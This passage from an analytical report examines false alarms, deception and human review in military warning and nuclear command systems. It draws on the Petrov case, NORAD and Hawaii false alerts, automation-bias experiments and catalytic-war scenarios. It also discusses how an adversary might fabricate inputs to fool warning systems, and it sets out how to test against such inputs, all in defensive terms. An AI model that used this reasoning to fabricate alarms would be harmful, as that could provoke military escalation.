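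Both reasons came from outside the satellite data, and a system programmed only to count missiles could not have used them. But they would have been much less useful against deliberate deception, because someone who knew what a Soviet officer expected could have simulated hundreds of missiles. Petrov's first reason could also have led him to dismiss a real attack if the United States had begun with a few missiles aimed at command posts.

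His second reason weakens as a system ages. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) point out that attacks are so rare that a warning system will correctly report "no attack" almost all the time. Its operators may then trust it too much when it reports one.

#### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026 a false report got past several people before anyone stopped it. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed the incident for CNN that September. A summary, ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), describes how it unfolded:

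1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East into a chatbot.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.
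4. The US military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found the error and called the operation off.

One source told CNN that the intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". Nobody has alleged deception. The account comes from four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say what the ship was actually carrying.

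People prevented the error from causing harm, but only at the last moment. They had time because boarding a ship takes a lot of preparation, whereas an air-defence crew might have had to decide within a minute. The standard format probably made things worse by making a chatbot's guess look like a finished assessment. An adversary could have exploited the same weakness by planting a false manifest.

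Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. That is plausible, but the public account does not include what the analyst did to check the answer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs war games at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source.

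#### Errors in the other direction

People also override machines that are right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

One night in December 2024, the crew of another American cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, mistook two US Navy fighters for Houthi anti-ship missiles. Firing required human approval, but this did not prevent the crew from shooting down one fighter and nearly hitting the other. Business Insider, which reviewed the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

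### What experiments have found

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, used advice when identifying aircraft. After five practice rounds, each participant saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change their answer.

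People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people who knew a little more and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that learning a little about AI makes people overconfident in it, while learning more helps them understand its limits. But these figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they are a better measure of willingness to follow AI than of automation bias.

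Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the first study, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
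| The same, counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for background | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow right AI advice, share of trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The middle row is the most useful because only wrong advice can mislead people. It shows that cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Training may explain the difference, but the groups differed in other ways too. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified only 52%, barely better than guessing, which gave them more reason to take advice.

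Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as evidence that both groups often distrusted good advice, but this is doubtful. They say the analysis covers advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, yet it includes 516 trials by cadets, close to the 524 that the design would produce if all AI advice in the easier rounds were included. Many of the cadets who were counted as rejecting correct advice had therefore probably already given the correct answer and had nothing to change.

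The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the tests were relevant, but a good record on genuine data could also make people more likely to accept a false result.

An officer facing a fabricated alarm would probably do worse than even the cadets' 8%. The cadets could compare the advice with a picture that nobody had falsified, but an officer may see only evidence the deceiver has chosen.

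#### The Nuclear Biscuit

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt studied a much more stressful decision in *The Nuclear Biscuit*, a virtual-reality simulation in which the participant is the US president during a nuclear alarm and has about 15 minutes to decide whether to retaliate. A journalist's account, ISPR's *15 minutes to save the world*, describes one run in which sensors indicated that Russia had launched 299 missiles. The national security adviser was stuck in traffic, and the military aide carrying the launch plans would not give advice.

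Between September and December 2021, Weiner and Kütt ran the simulation with Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security describes the work as one experiment and two controlled observations. It says the results cast doubt on the assumption in US policy that a president would weigh the options rationally. The summary omits the number of participants and how many chose to launch, so it is weak evidence of how often a false alarm would lead to war. A headset also can't reproduce the fear a real president would feel, though that fear seems unlikely to make the decision more careful.

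#### Threats from an automated launch system

Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether automating a nuclear launch makes a threat more convincing. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft there. In one version, Vladimir Putin would order the strike. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically as soon as it detected that NATO had used these weapons.

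In a survey of 800 British adults, the automated threat raised respondents' estimates of the chance of a nuclear strike by about 12 percentage points. It also raised the share who strongly opposed defying Russia from 11% to 20%. A second survey of about 1,060 adults, with less dramatic wording, again found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was not statistically significant.

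The results differed for 117 members of the British parliament, who put the chance of a strike at about 39% in both versions but were about nine points less likely to support defying the automated threat. The public thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, while the politicians saw no clear difference.

These surveys suggest that a state could gain something from giving up human control, which may tempt it to do so. If it did, a fabricated report of a single NATO missile could start a nuclear war in the scenario. The surveys did not test how anyone would handle a false alarm.

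### What makes human review real

A human check is worth having only if it catches enough false alarms to make up for the delay. A reviewer who approves nearly everything slows the response to real attacks and prevents few mistaken ones. If there are ten fabricated alarms for every real one, and delaying the response to a real attack does five times as much harm as a mistaken response, the reviewer has to catch at least half of the fabrications. If the reviewer also rejects one real attack in ten, and missing an attack does 20 times as much harm as a mistaken response, the reviewer has to catch at least 70% of them.

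Whether reviewers can reach such figures depends partly on how much time they have. On the first day of its 2026 war with Iran, the United States struck about 1,000 targets, or one every 86 seconds. One was an elementary school in Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating reports that outdated data was the likely cause. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take seven people working around the clock, a small burden for an army. But commanders often adopt such software to save staff, which leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in one US Army corps used the same targeting system, Maven, to match the work of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

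Reviewers also need evidence that did not pass through the system they are checking. In the ship incident, someone who knew what the listed goods were could have read the manifest itself. Falcone and colleagues imagine a warning officer in 2028 who used to check alarms against the raw sensor data, until a modernised system made those data inaccessible. He still has to approve the alarm, but has nothing to compare it with. Where possible, reviewers should also record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer, as participants did in the aircraft experiments. This makes it harder to adopt that answer without noticing.

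Time and evidence are of little use to an officer who cannot reject an alarm. When superiors punish an officer for rejecting one, as Petrov's did, other officers learn to pass alarms on. The rules should state who may stop a response and what evidence is enough to justify stopping it, and should protect anyone who does so in good faith. They should also account for mistaken refusals, since an officer who is free to reject every alarm could miss a real attack.

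The way options are presented can also affect the decision. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a survey experiment in which Weiner offered people several nuclear options. More of them declined to launch when "don't launch" was on the list, although they could refuse either way. Most presidents would presumably know that they can refuse, but they may not think of it in time. Weiner recommends that advisers present not launching as prominently as every other option.

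### Delaying retaliation

The surest way to give people more time is to make the response less urgent. In 1979 the United States adopted "launch under attack", an option to fire its land-based missiles before incoming ones could destroy them. An intercontinental missile's flight lasts 30 minutes, and planners set aside at least five of those for the launch sequence, which leaves at most 25 for everything else.

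Falcone and colleagues propose replacing this with "decide under attack", an idea from Admiral James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD. The president could give an order that takes effect later and cancel it if the warning proved false. The order would stand if the president died or lost contact. The president could also limit the first steps, for example by readying submarines and land-based missiles while keeping bombers on the ground.

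Delaying retaliation would remove much of the reason to fabricate an attack, since a false warning would no longer force an immediate choice. Retaliation does not stop missiles already in flight, so launching immediately would save no more lives than launching an hour later, unless it destroyed weapons that the attacker had not yet fired.

The main objection is that a state that waits may lose the means to retaliate. An attack could destroy missiles in their silos, kill the leadership and cut communications with surviving forces. If an adversary believed this would work, it would have more reason to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise a 2019 article by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave so little time to respond that the United States might need an automated system for retaliation.

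For the United States, this objection is fairly weak. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles survived a first strike. Many Russian silos would be empty by then, so the United States would have more warheads per remaining target than before. It also has submarines at sea, which are very hard to find. The leadership and its communications are more vulnerable than the weapons, which is the problem a standing order is meant to solve.

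But an adversary could exploit the standing order by fabricating an attack, waiting for the president to give the order, and then cutting communications so that nobody could cancel it. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge this potential weakness, but reply that other means of communication would still be working if no missiles had landed, and that the delay would leave time to use them. A stronger safeguard would be for the order to lapse unless several kinds of sensor confirmed nuclear explosions on American soil. That would make it much harder to cause a launch with false data alone.

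The objection is stronger for a state with a few dozen missiles at known bases and no submarines. It could lose all its weapons if it waits, so it may refuse to delay unless it has first hidden or protected some of them.

### Current US rules

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Kahn and colleagues still cited the 2023 version as US policy in May 2026.

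The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation, and a person does not have to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most weapons that select and engage targets on their own, once before development and again before use. Some defensive weapons are exempt if an operator supervises them, such as those that protect crewed ships and bases from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The deputy secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

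The directive requires testing to show that a weapon will work as expected against an adversary that adapts and takes realistic countermeasures, which can include false inputs. But it excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not restrict a programme like MonsterMind. It also does not cover software that only supplies information, such as the chatbot in the ship incident.

Separate rules apply to nuclear weapons. In the United States, only the president can order their use, and no one else has to agree. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. In late 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI must not weaken the principle that carrying out such a decision requires deliberate human action. The United States and China also issued a joint statement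 on human control in late 2024.

Warning systems already rely heavily on automation. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the American ones as semi-automated. A person can therefore make every decision the rules require and still depend on software for nearly everything they know about an attack. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that using AI across the command system could give leaders false confidence in their information.

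The known changes in 2026 mostly concern how quickly the armed forces adopt AI and who oversees it. In late September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had promised to remove bureaucratic barriers to AI, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee the use of drones and AI. After the Minab strike, the software company Palantir changed Maven so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. This should help with outdated data, but it applies to one product. The same false report could also pass a second automated check as easily as the first. None of the public rules sets a minimum time for human review or requires the reviewer to see separate evidence.

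## Testing a warning system without setting off a real response

A defender has to give a warning system and its operators false inputs to learn whether they would resist them. Test data that look like a real attack can cause a real alarm if they reach the people and machines that respond to attacks. Drills and even routine equipment checks carry the same risk. Official inquiries into false alarms at NORAD in 1979 and 1980, and in Hawaii in 2018, explain how this can happen and what might prevent it.

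### A simulated attack on NORAD's live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing its new warning computers with software that simulated a Soviet missile attack. The simulated attack appeared simultaneously on the regular warning display and on screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching North America.

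Ten fighters and the aircraft from which the president would command US forces in a nuclear war took off, though the president was not aboard. The satellite and radar readings soon showed that the alert was false, because the test data had entered the system after the sensors and did not appear in their readings. Five days later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

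According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the simulation was already running as a test when it moved to the live display for reasons nobody could explain. It describes press reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape as a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the failure.

NORAD chose a remedy that would work even if nobody found the cause of the false alert. It set up a separate test centre in Colorado Springs, which began work in September 1980. The centre's computers worked like those in Cheyenne Mountain but had no electrical connection to them. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited the US government for Congress, put the cost at $16 million. GAO concluded that this type of false alert should not recur, because NORAD no longer tested software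 on the live system.

That conclusion is reasonable for software, but testing a copy of a system can't reveal a fault in one particular component of the original. NORAD had to deal with such a fault before the test centre opened.

### A line check that looked like an attack

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check the lines. Hart and Goldwater explain that these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some zeros with 2s at random. The first incident, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it.

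At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Its officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Soon afterwards, the Pentagon received a warning of submarine-launched missiles too.

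The mismatched displays helped the command posts recognise the false data within minutes, but the incident lasted about half an hour. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so its staff could not see what the others were seeing. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. That kind of conference automatically triggered precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

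NORAD next tried to find the fault by running the system exactly as it had run on 3 June. On the afternoon of 6 June the error came back. The lines to the other command posts were still connected, so Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received new warnings, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD had changed its software to recognise a repeat, but the U.S. Department of Defense memorandum to Carter says the change did not immediately identify the error.

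After this second alarm, NORAD switched to its standby computer. If it had switched before the test and connected the suspect equipment to dummy receivers, engineers could probably have looked for the fault without alarming anyone.

NORAD then removed the space for the number of missiles from its line checks. It added a display that showed staff what they were sending, an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning went out, and software that checked each outgoing message against its source data. GAO adds that NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning.

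The new message format was probably the most useful change, because a random error could no longer easily turn a line check into an attack warning. But NORAD had fixed only the causes it knew about. In 1985 GAO testified, in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, that false events were still occurring.

### The Hawaii missile alert

In 2017 the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency began preparing for a North Korean missile attack. In its drills, someone imitated a warning call from US Pacific Command, and the officers on duty worked through a checklist. They finished by sending a test alert, which was supposed to stop at the computers of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

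On 13 January 2018, the night supervisor decided to run a drill as the day shift took over. The day supervisor heard about it only minutes beforehand, thought it was for the night shift, and so was not there to supervise. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, presented the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and telephone networks:

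| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | The night supervisor plays a recorded warning to the day shift over the telephone |
| 8:07 | An officer sends a live missile alert to phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert, which stops further transmission but tells nobody that it was false |
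| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:30 | The agency calls FEMA, which agrees within a minute on the type of message to use for a correction |
| 8:45 | The agency sends the correction to phones, televisions and radios |

The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included "this is not a drill", which belonged in a real alert. The officer who sent the alert later reported hearing the second phrase but not the first. The other officers understood that it was an exercise. The FCC could not interview the officer, so Wiley left open whether the officer had believed in the attack or had picked the wrong item from the menu.

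The software made either mistake easy. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the state's own inquiry, found that the test alert and the live alert were in the same drop-down menu. The software displayed the same prompt before sending either one, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" A clearer prompt would have helped an officer who had clicked on the wrong item, but not one who believed that missiles were coming.

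A second officer's approval would have stopped the alert in both cases because only one officer had misunderstood, as McGinnis (2018) told the Senate on behalf of the FCC in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*. Requiring a second approval, like splitting a launch code between officers, protects less well against deliberate deception than against one officer's mistake.

#### Why the correction took 38 minutes

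The agency knew almost at once that the alert was false, but it had prepared no way to tell the public. Oliveira found that staff had practised the missile checklist 26 times. None of the checklist's 20 steps covered a false alert, and the drill ended after the seventh step. The agency's planners had noticed that the checklist needed an "all clear" message, but nobody had added one.

Staff also wrongly believed that they had to consult FEMA before sending a correction. After FEMA agreed, they took about another 15 minutes to write and send it. Meanwhile, calls from the public jammed the agency's telephone lines. The governor could not post a correction sooner because he did not know his Twitter password.

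#### What Hawaii changed

The agency suspended its missile drills and began requiring two officers for every alert, test or real. It also wrote a correction message in advance, required notice to supervisors before any drill, and asked its software supplier to separate tests from live alerts more clearly. Oliveira also recommended setting up a practice computer and removing "this is not a drill" from drill scripts.

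Frequent drills had added to the risk. KSL's *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills* reports that the agency had held six in the previous eight days, far more than usual. The FCC's final report, summarised in NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018), also advised agencies to limit who may write or change a drill message.

These changes did not cover everyone who could cause an alarm. In September 2019 an error during a Honolulu police training exercise set off emergency sirens on Oahu, according to the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency's *Erroneous Siren Sounding* (2019).

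Drill materials can also help someone fabricate an alarm. When the state released the recording from January 2018, it removed most of the words. A spokesman quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Heavily redacted recording of missile alert drill is released* (2018) explained that Pacific Command would use the same or similar language in a real warning, so someone could copy it to make a false call. Defenders should therefore protect test scripts and recordings as carefully as real messages.

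### Running a test safely

Each of these alarms could have been prevented or shortened by simple precautions. A defender could run a test in this order:

1. Keep the live warning service running on equipment that has no part in the test.
2. Run the test on separate equipment. If that is impossible, put a label on every item of test data that every display will show.
3. Physically disconnect whatever the system could set off, such as sirens, weapons and lines to other command posts. Send a harmless message first to confirm that nothing gets through.
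4. Give written notice to the supervisors and to anyone outside who might see or hear of the test.
5. Name one person who can stop the test at any moment and who has no other task during it.
6. Have a correction message ready to send through every channel that a false alarm could reach, and make sure the staff on duty can send it without asking permission.
7. Afterwards, remove the test data and confirm that every line and response works again.

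The test system's outputs have to be physically disconnected because a software setting may fail unexpectedly, as it apparently did in 1979. Telephones count as outputs too. An operator who believes the simulated attack is real may call a headquarters or a family member, so the test room needs its own telephone exchange, or the people the operator might call need to know about the test.

Labelling data as a test works well for testing equipment, but not for testing people, because they can see from the label that the attack is not real. To find out whether operators can recognise a deception, the defender has to use separate equipment and leave the data unlabelled. The operators need not know what is coming, as long as their supervisors do and the operators' actions cannot have any effect outside the room.

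An adversary could also add a test label to genuine data so that the system ignores a real attack. Live equipment that receives data labelled as a test should therefore alert its operators instead of discarding the data.

The person in charge also needs a way to announce that a real alarm has arrived during the test. An agreed code word is better than "this is not a drill", because a test script might include that phrase by mistake.

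### Designing the trials

A safe test can still be too easy. How much a result is worth depends on what the people playing the deceiver know:

| Deceiver | What they know | What the trials measure |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Only public information | Resistance to obvious tricks |
| Informed | Detection thresholds, message formats and sensor coverage | Whether the system is still safe if its secrets leak |
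| Adaptive | The same, plus how the system reacted to each earlier attempt | How many attempts it takes to succeed |

WARBENCH contradicted randomly chosen facts, so it is closest to a test against a naive deceiver. A system that has passed only tests of this kind may have succeeded because the deceiver knew too little.

Each deceiver should try both single and coordinated false inputs. A false radar track alone tests whether the system checks for confirmation. A false track with a matching infrared signal and a planted report tests how the system responds when the confirmation is also false. A defence that does very well against single inputs can still fail completely against coordinated ones, so testers should report the two sets of results separately.

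#### Including real threats

A system that ignores everything will never fall for a deception. The trials therefore have to include realistic attacks that it ought to report. Suppose a crew goes through 60 sessions:

| Session | Number | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| False input only | 20 | No response |
| Real threat only | 20 | Response |
| False input, then a real threat | 10 | No response to the false input, then a response to the threat |
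| Nothing unusual | 10 | No response |

A crew that never responded would be right in the 30 of 60 sessions that contained only a false input, but it would miss all 30 attacks. A crew that responded to everything would catch the attacks but fall for all 30 false inputs. Testers should therefore report the rate of missed attacks and the rate of successful deceptions separately.

The ten mixed sessions address a question that Senators Hart and Goldwater raised about June 1980. The command posts had recognised the false data, but there was some confusion while they looked for the cause, and the senators asked whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack at that point. An adversary might send false data to create such confusion.

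The order of the sessions should be random. But a crew that sees an attack in half its sessions will still expect one, while a crew on ordinary duty may never see one in its career. So the trials may make crews look quicker to respond, and easier to deceive, than they would be on a normal night. Long quiet periods between events reduce this problem but lengthen the trials.

Testers should also ask why the crew rejected each false input. If an operator recognized one because simulated aircraft always turn at the same rate, the test exposed a flaw in the simulator and is only weak evidence that the operator can detect deception.

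### How much a clean record proves

If a system fails a share *p* of trials and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this is close to *e* to the power −*np*, where *e* is about 2.718. It falls to 5% when *np* is about 3.

After *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. With 300 failure-free trials, the upper bound is about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free trials.

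One failure among those 30,000 trials would raise the bound to about one in 6,300. Testers who allowed for one failure from the start would need about 47,000 trials to support the original claim. If engineers repair the flaw, the count should start again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

Software can run 30,000 trials in about three and a half days at ten seconds each. But if each trial takes a crew 15 minutes, the total is 7,500 hours, or almost four years of eight-hour working days. For a system that depends on human judgement, a bound of about 1% is more realistic, since 300 trials take only 75 hours. But a 1% failure rate would still give an adversary who makes a hundred independent attempts a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

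#### Trials that are not independent

Repeating a trial does not always add evidence. If testers play each of 300 recordings 100 times to software that always gives the same answer to the same input, they have 30,000 results but only 300 independent trials, so the bound is 1% rather than one in 10,000.

An adaptive deceiver's attempts are not independent either, because each one builds on the last. Testers can treat a whole campaign as one trial, which starts with a new team that knows nothing of earlier attempts and ends when the team succeeds or reaches an agreed limit. If thirty campaigns all failed, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 10% for similar teams working under the same limit.

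#### Deceptions that nobody tried

The bound applies only to the mixture of deceptions in the trials. Suppose testers run 5,000 trials of each of six kinds of deception, and all 30,000 are clean. The bound for the whole mixture is one in 10,000, but the bound for each kind, based on only 5,000 trials, is about one in 1,700. The weaker bound is the relevant one because an adversary can always use the kind that works best.

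The trials put no bound on how often the system would fail against a seventh kind that nobody tried. It might fail every time, and the 30,000 results would be the same. Including the seventh kind very rarely would hardly help. If it made up one trial in 100,000 and always succeeded, there would still be a 74% chance that it never came up in 30,000 trials. The historical false-alarm counts can't provide a bound either.

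Testers should therefore state which kinds of deception they tried, and add new ones after every incident. They should also consider when to stop repeating the old ones. Going from 3,000 trials without a failure to 30,000 lowers the upper bound on the failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, but only for deceptions the system already resists. A few trials of a new kind could reveal a deception that works every time.

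## Keeping a fabricated attack from starting a war

A catalytic war is one that a third party provokes between two other states. It is named after the chemical catalyst because the third party hopes to set off a reaction and emerge unharmed. Cold War strategists such as Herman Kahn, who discussed the danger in 1960, mainly worried that a small or new nuclear power would provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

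Many people thought a third party could not feasibly provoke a war between two nuclear states. Johnson (2021) revived the idea in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, arguing that a group that wants to cause a nuclear catastrophe may soon find this easier than getting a bomb of its own.

### The argument and its weak points

Four things have to happen in turn:

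1. A third party fabricates convincing evidence that one nuclear state is attacking another, or is about to.
2. The state that receives the evidence blames the other nuclear state.
3. It takes military action before it discovers the error.
4. The other side answers.

If each of the four steps had one chance in five of succeeding, the plan would work about once in 625 attempts. A crisis could make every step more likely to succeed. If each had one chance in two, the plan would work about once in 16 attempts. A safeguard that cut one step's chance to one in 20 would lower that to about once in 160.

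Fabricating the evidence is hard if the warning system has many sensors of different kinds. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, writes that an intruder would need a separate way into each, and that software can compare the readings and discard those that don't fit. Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, also stresses the difficulty of gaining covert control over nuclear command systems. But Schneider thinks the centres that process all the sensors' data are more vulnerable, and that false data there may be the most dangerous form of cyberattack on them. A third party might not even need to touch the warning system, since the chatbot's error about a Chinese ship put American aircraft in the air without any false sensor readings.

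The deceiver also needs the target to blame the wrong state. In his summary of the article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Johnson suggests deceiving both states at once, so that each blames the other. Cyberattacks are hard to trace, and leaders in a crisis already expect the worst of their rival. But officials who know that an attack is hard to trace also have a reason to wait. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów during a Russian attack on Ukraine, and early news reports blamed Russia. By the next day Polish and NATO leaders thought a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile was the likely cause, and nobody had struck back. A week after the drones entered Poland in 2025, officials were still arguing about whether Russia had intended it.

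A nuclear alarm allows much less time. Johnson and Krabill (2020), in *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons*, report that NORAD's operators have under three minutes to assess and confirm the first signs of an attack. Even so, people have tended to hold back, and Schneider judges from past cases that they have been "overly cautious about nuclear false alarms". Pavel Podvig told Coda Story that a preliminary launch command once went out to Russian missile units by mistake. Only one division's command post carried out the procedure. The others decided the command had to be an error, because a surprise attack with no rising tension beforehand made no sense to them.

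That reasoning would not help in a crisis, when tension has already risen. The record is also biased, since a false alarm that had ended in nuclear war would have left few people to study it. Delaying retaliation until the evidence is clear would reduce this step's chance of success much more than any of these habits of caution would.

Hardly anyone doubts that a state would answer a nuclear strike if it still could. The last step is less certain, though, because the first mistaken action would probably be smaller, such as putting bombers on alert, and the other side could choose not to match it. If it responded in kind, each side would have real evidence that the other was preparing for war, and the third party would no longer need to fabricate any.

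A government would have to be desperate, or badly mistaken about its own safety, to start a nuclear war by fabricating an attack, because it would face fallout, economic collapse and the anger of any survivors who found out. A terrorist group might care less about these consequences, but it would find the deception harder to carry out.

### Whether any war has begun this way

No nuclear war has begun, and nobody has shown that a third party has ever started a conventional war by feeding false data to a warning system.

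The closest case is probably the Six-Day War of 1967. In mid-May the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria. Egypt's chief of staff went to Syria and reported finding no sign of them, but President Nasser continued moving his army into Sinai. Three weeks later Israel attacked Egypt. Historians disagree about whether Soviet officials knew the report was false and whether they wanted a war, and Nasser had other reasons for confronting Israel. The case is still troubling for defenders, because finding the error in time did not stop Egypt's deployment.

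A fake report also drew a nuclear threat in 2016. The website AWD News claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, and Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious. According to the Modern War Institute, this shows how much damage such a fake could do. The exchange is good evidence that a minister can believe a crude fake and respond in public, but much weaker evidence that a fake could lead to a launch order.

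### Deepfakes and AI-enabled deception

Deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos, images or recordings, have already circulated in wartime. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) describes one from 2022 in which President Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to put down their weapons. Another, in 2023, led people to believe that President Putin had declared a full mobilisation. In May 2025, while India and Pakistan were fighting, some Indian news outlets repeated a doctored video in which Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two aircraft. No public evidence suggests that any of these deepfakes affected a decision about nuclear weapons.

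The article's larger claim, that a deepfake could convince a leader that a nuclear first strike was under way, is hypothetical, and so are the better known examples in Johnson's work. In one, State A hires hackers to make a video of State B's commanders planning a surprise attack on State C, and leaks it into State C's AI intelligence systems. State C attacks, and State B strikes back. Johnson and Krabill presented this scenario in 2020, labelled it fictional, and added that AI's effect on nuclear security was still "largely theoretical". Johnson also accepts, in a similar scenario about mobile missile launchers, that software might expose the fake or the accused state might reassure its rival in time.

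Warnings have become more common since then. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (July 2026) lists the risk that an adversary could corrupt the data used by AI in nuclear operations. It also warns that if conventional and nuclear command systems share equipment, a state could mistake a cyberattack on the conventional system for a threat to its nuclear weapons. Tucker's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) reports a similar warning from a US special operations leader. These are informed opinions about the future, and neither source adds a case in which AI deception brought two nuclear states closer to war.

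A fake video would be poor evidence of a missile attack, because leaders would expect satellites and radars to show the missiles. It could be more dangerous if it made an attack seem likely before an alarm occurred. In the earlier example, if a deepfake persuaded analysts that an attack was a hundred times as likely as before, they would take a single alarm to mean a 50% chance of attack instead of 1%. The deceiver could then wait for an ordinary false alarm or cause one by fooling only one sensor.

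Deepfakes can also make people disbelieve things that are true. Sharon Weiner told Coda Story that officials with good data may still assume an adversary faked it, and then they can't trust their own assessment. In a crisis, this would make a genuine reassurance from the other side less useful.

### War games on vulnerable nuclear command systems

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested whether fear of a cyberattack on nuclear command systems would lead people to strike first. Over two years, 580 players took part in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71% were American, and 16% described themselves as nuclear experts.

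Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State", which had nuclear weapons and an equally strong rival. In the first scenario, the rival stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and threatened to use any means to hold it. In the second, the rival invaded and readied its nuclear forces, and the players heard that it was considering using them first. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario but faced no live opponent.

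The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had a cyberweapon that would probably stop the rival from launching its nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the rival had such a weapon against them. For the remaining teams, either both of these were true or neither was.

| What the team was told | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
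|---|---|---|
| Only we have the cyberweapon | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides have it | 38% | 11% |
| Only the rival has it | 28% | 0% |
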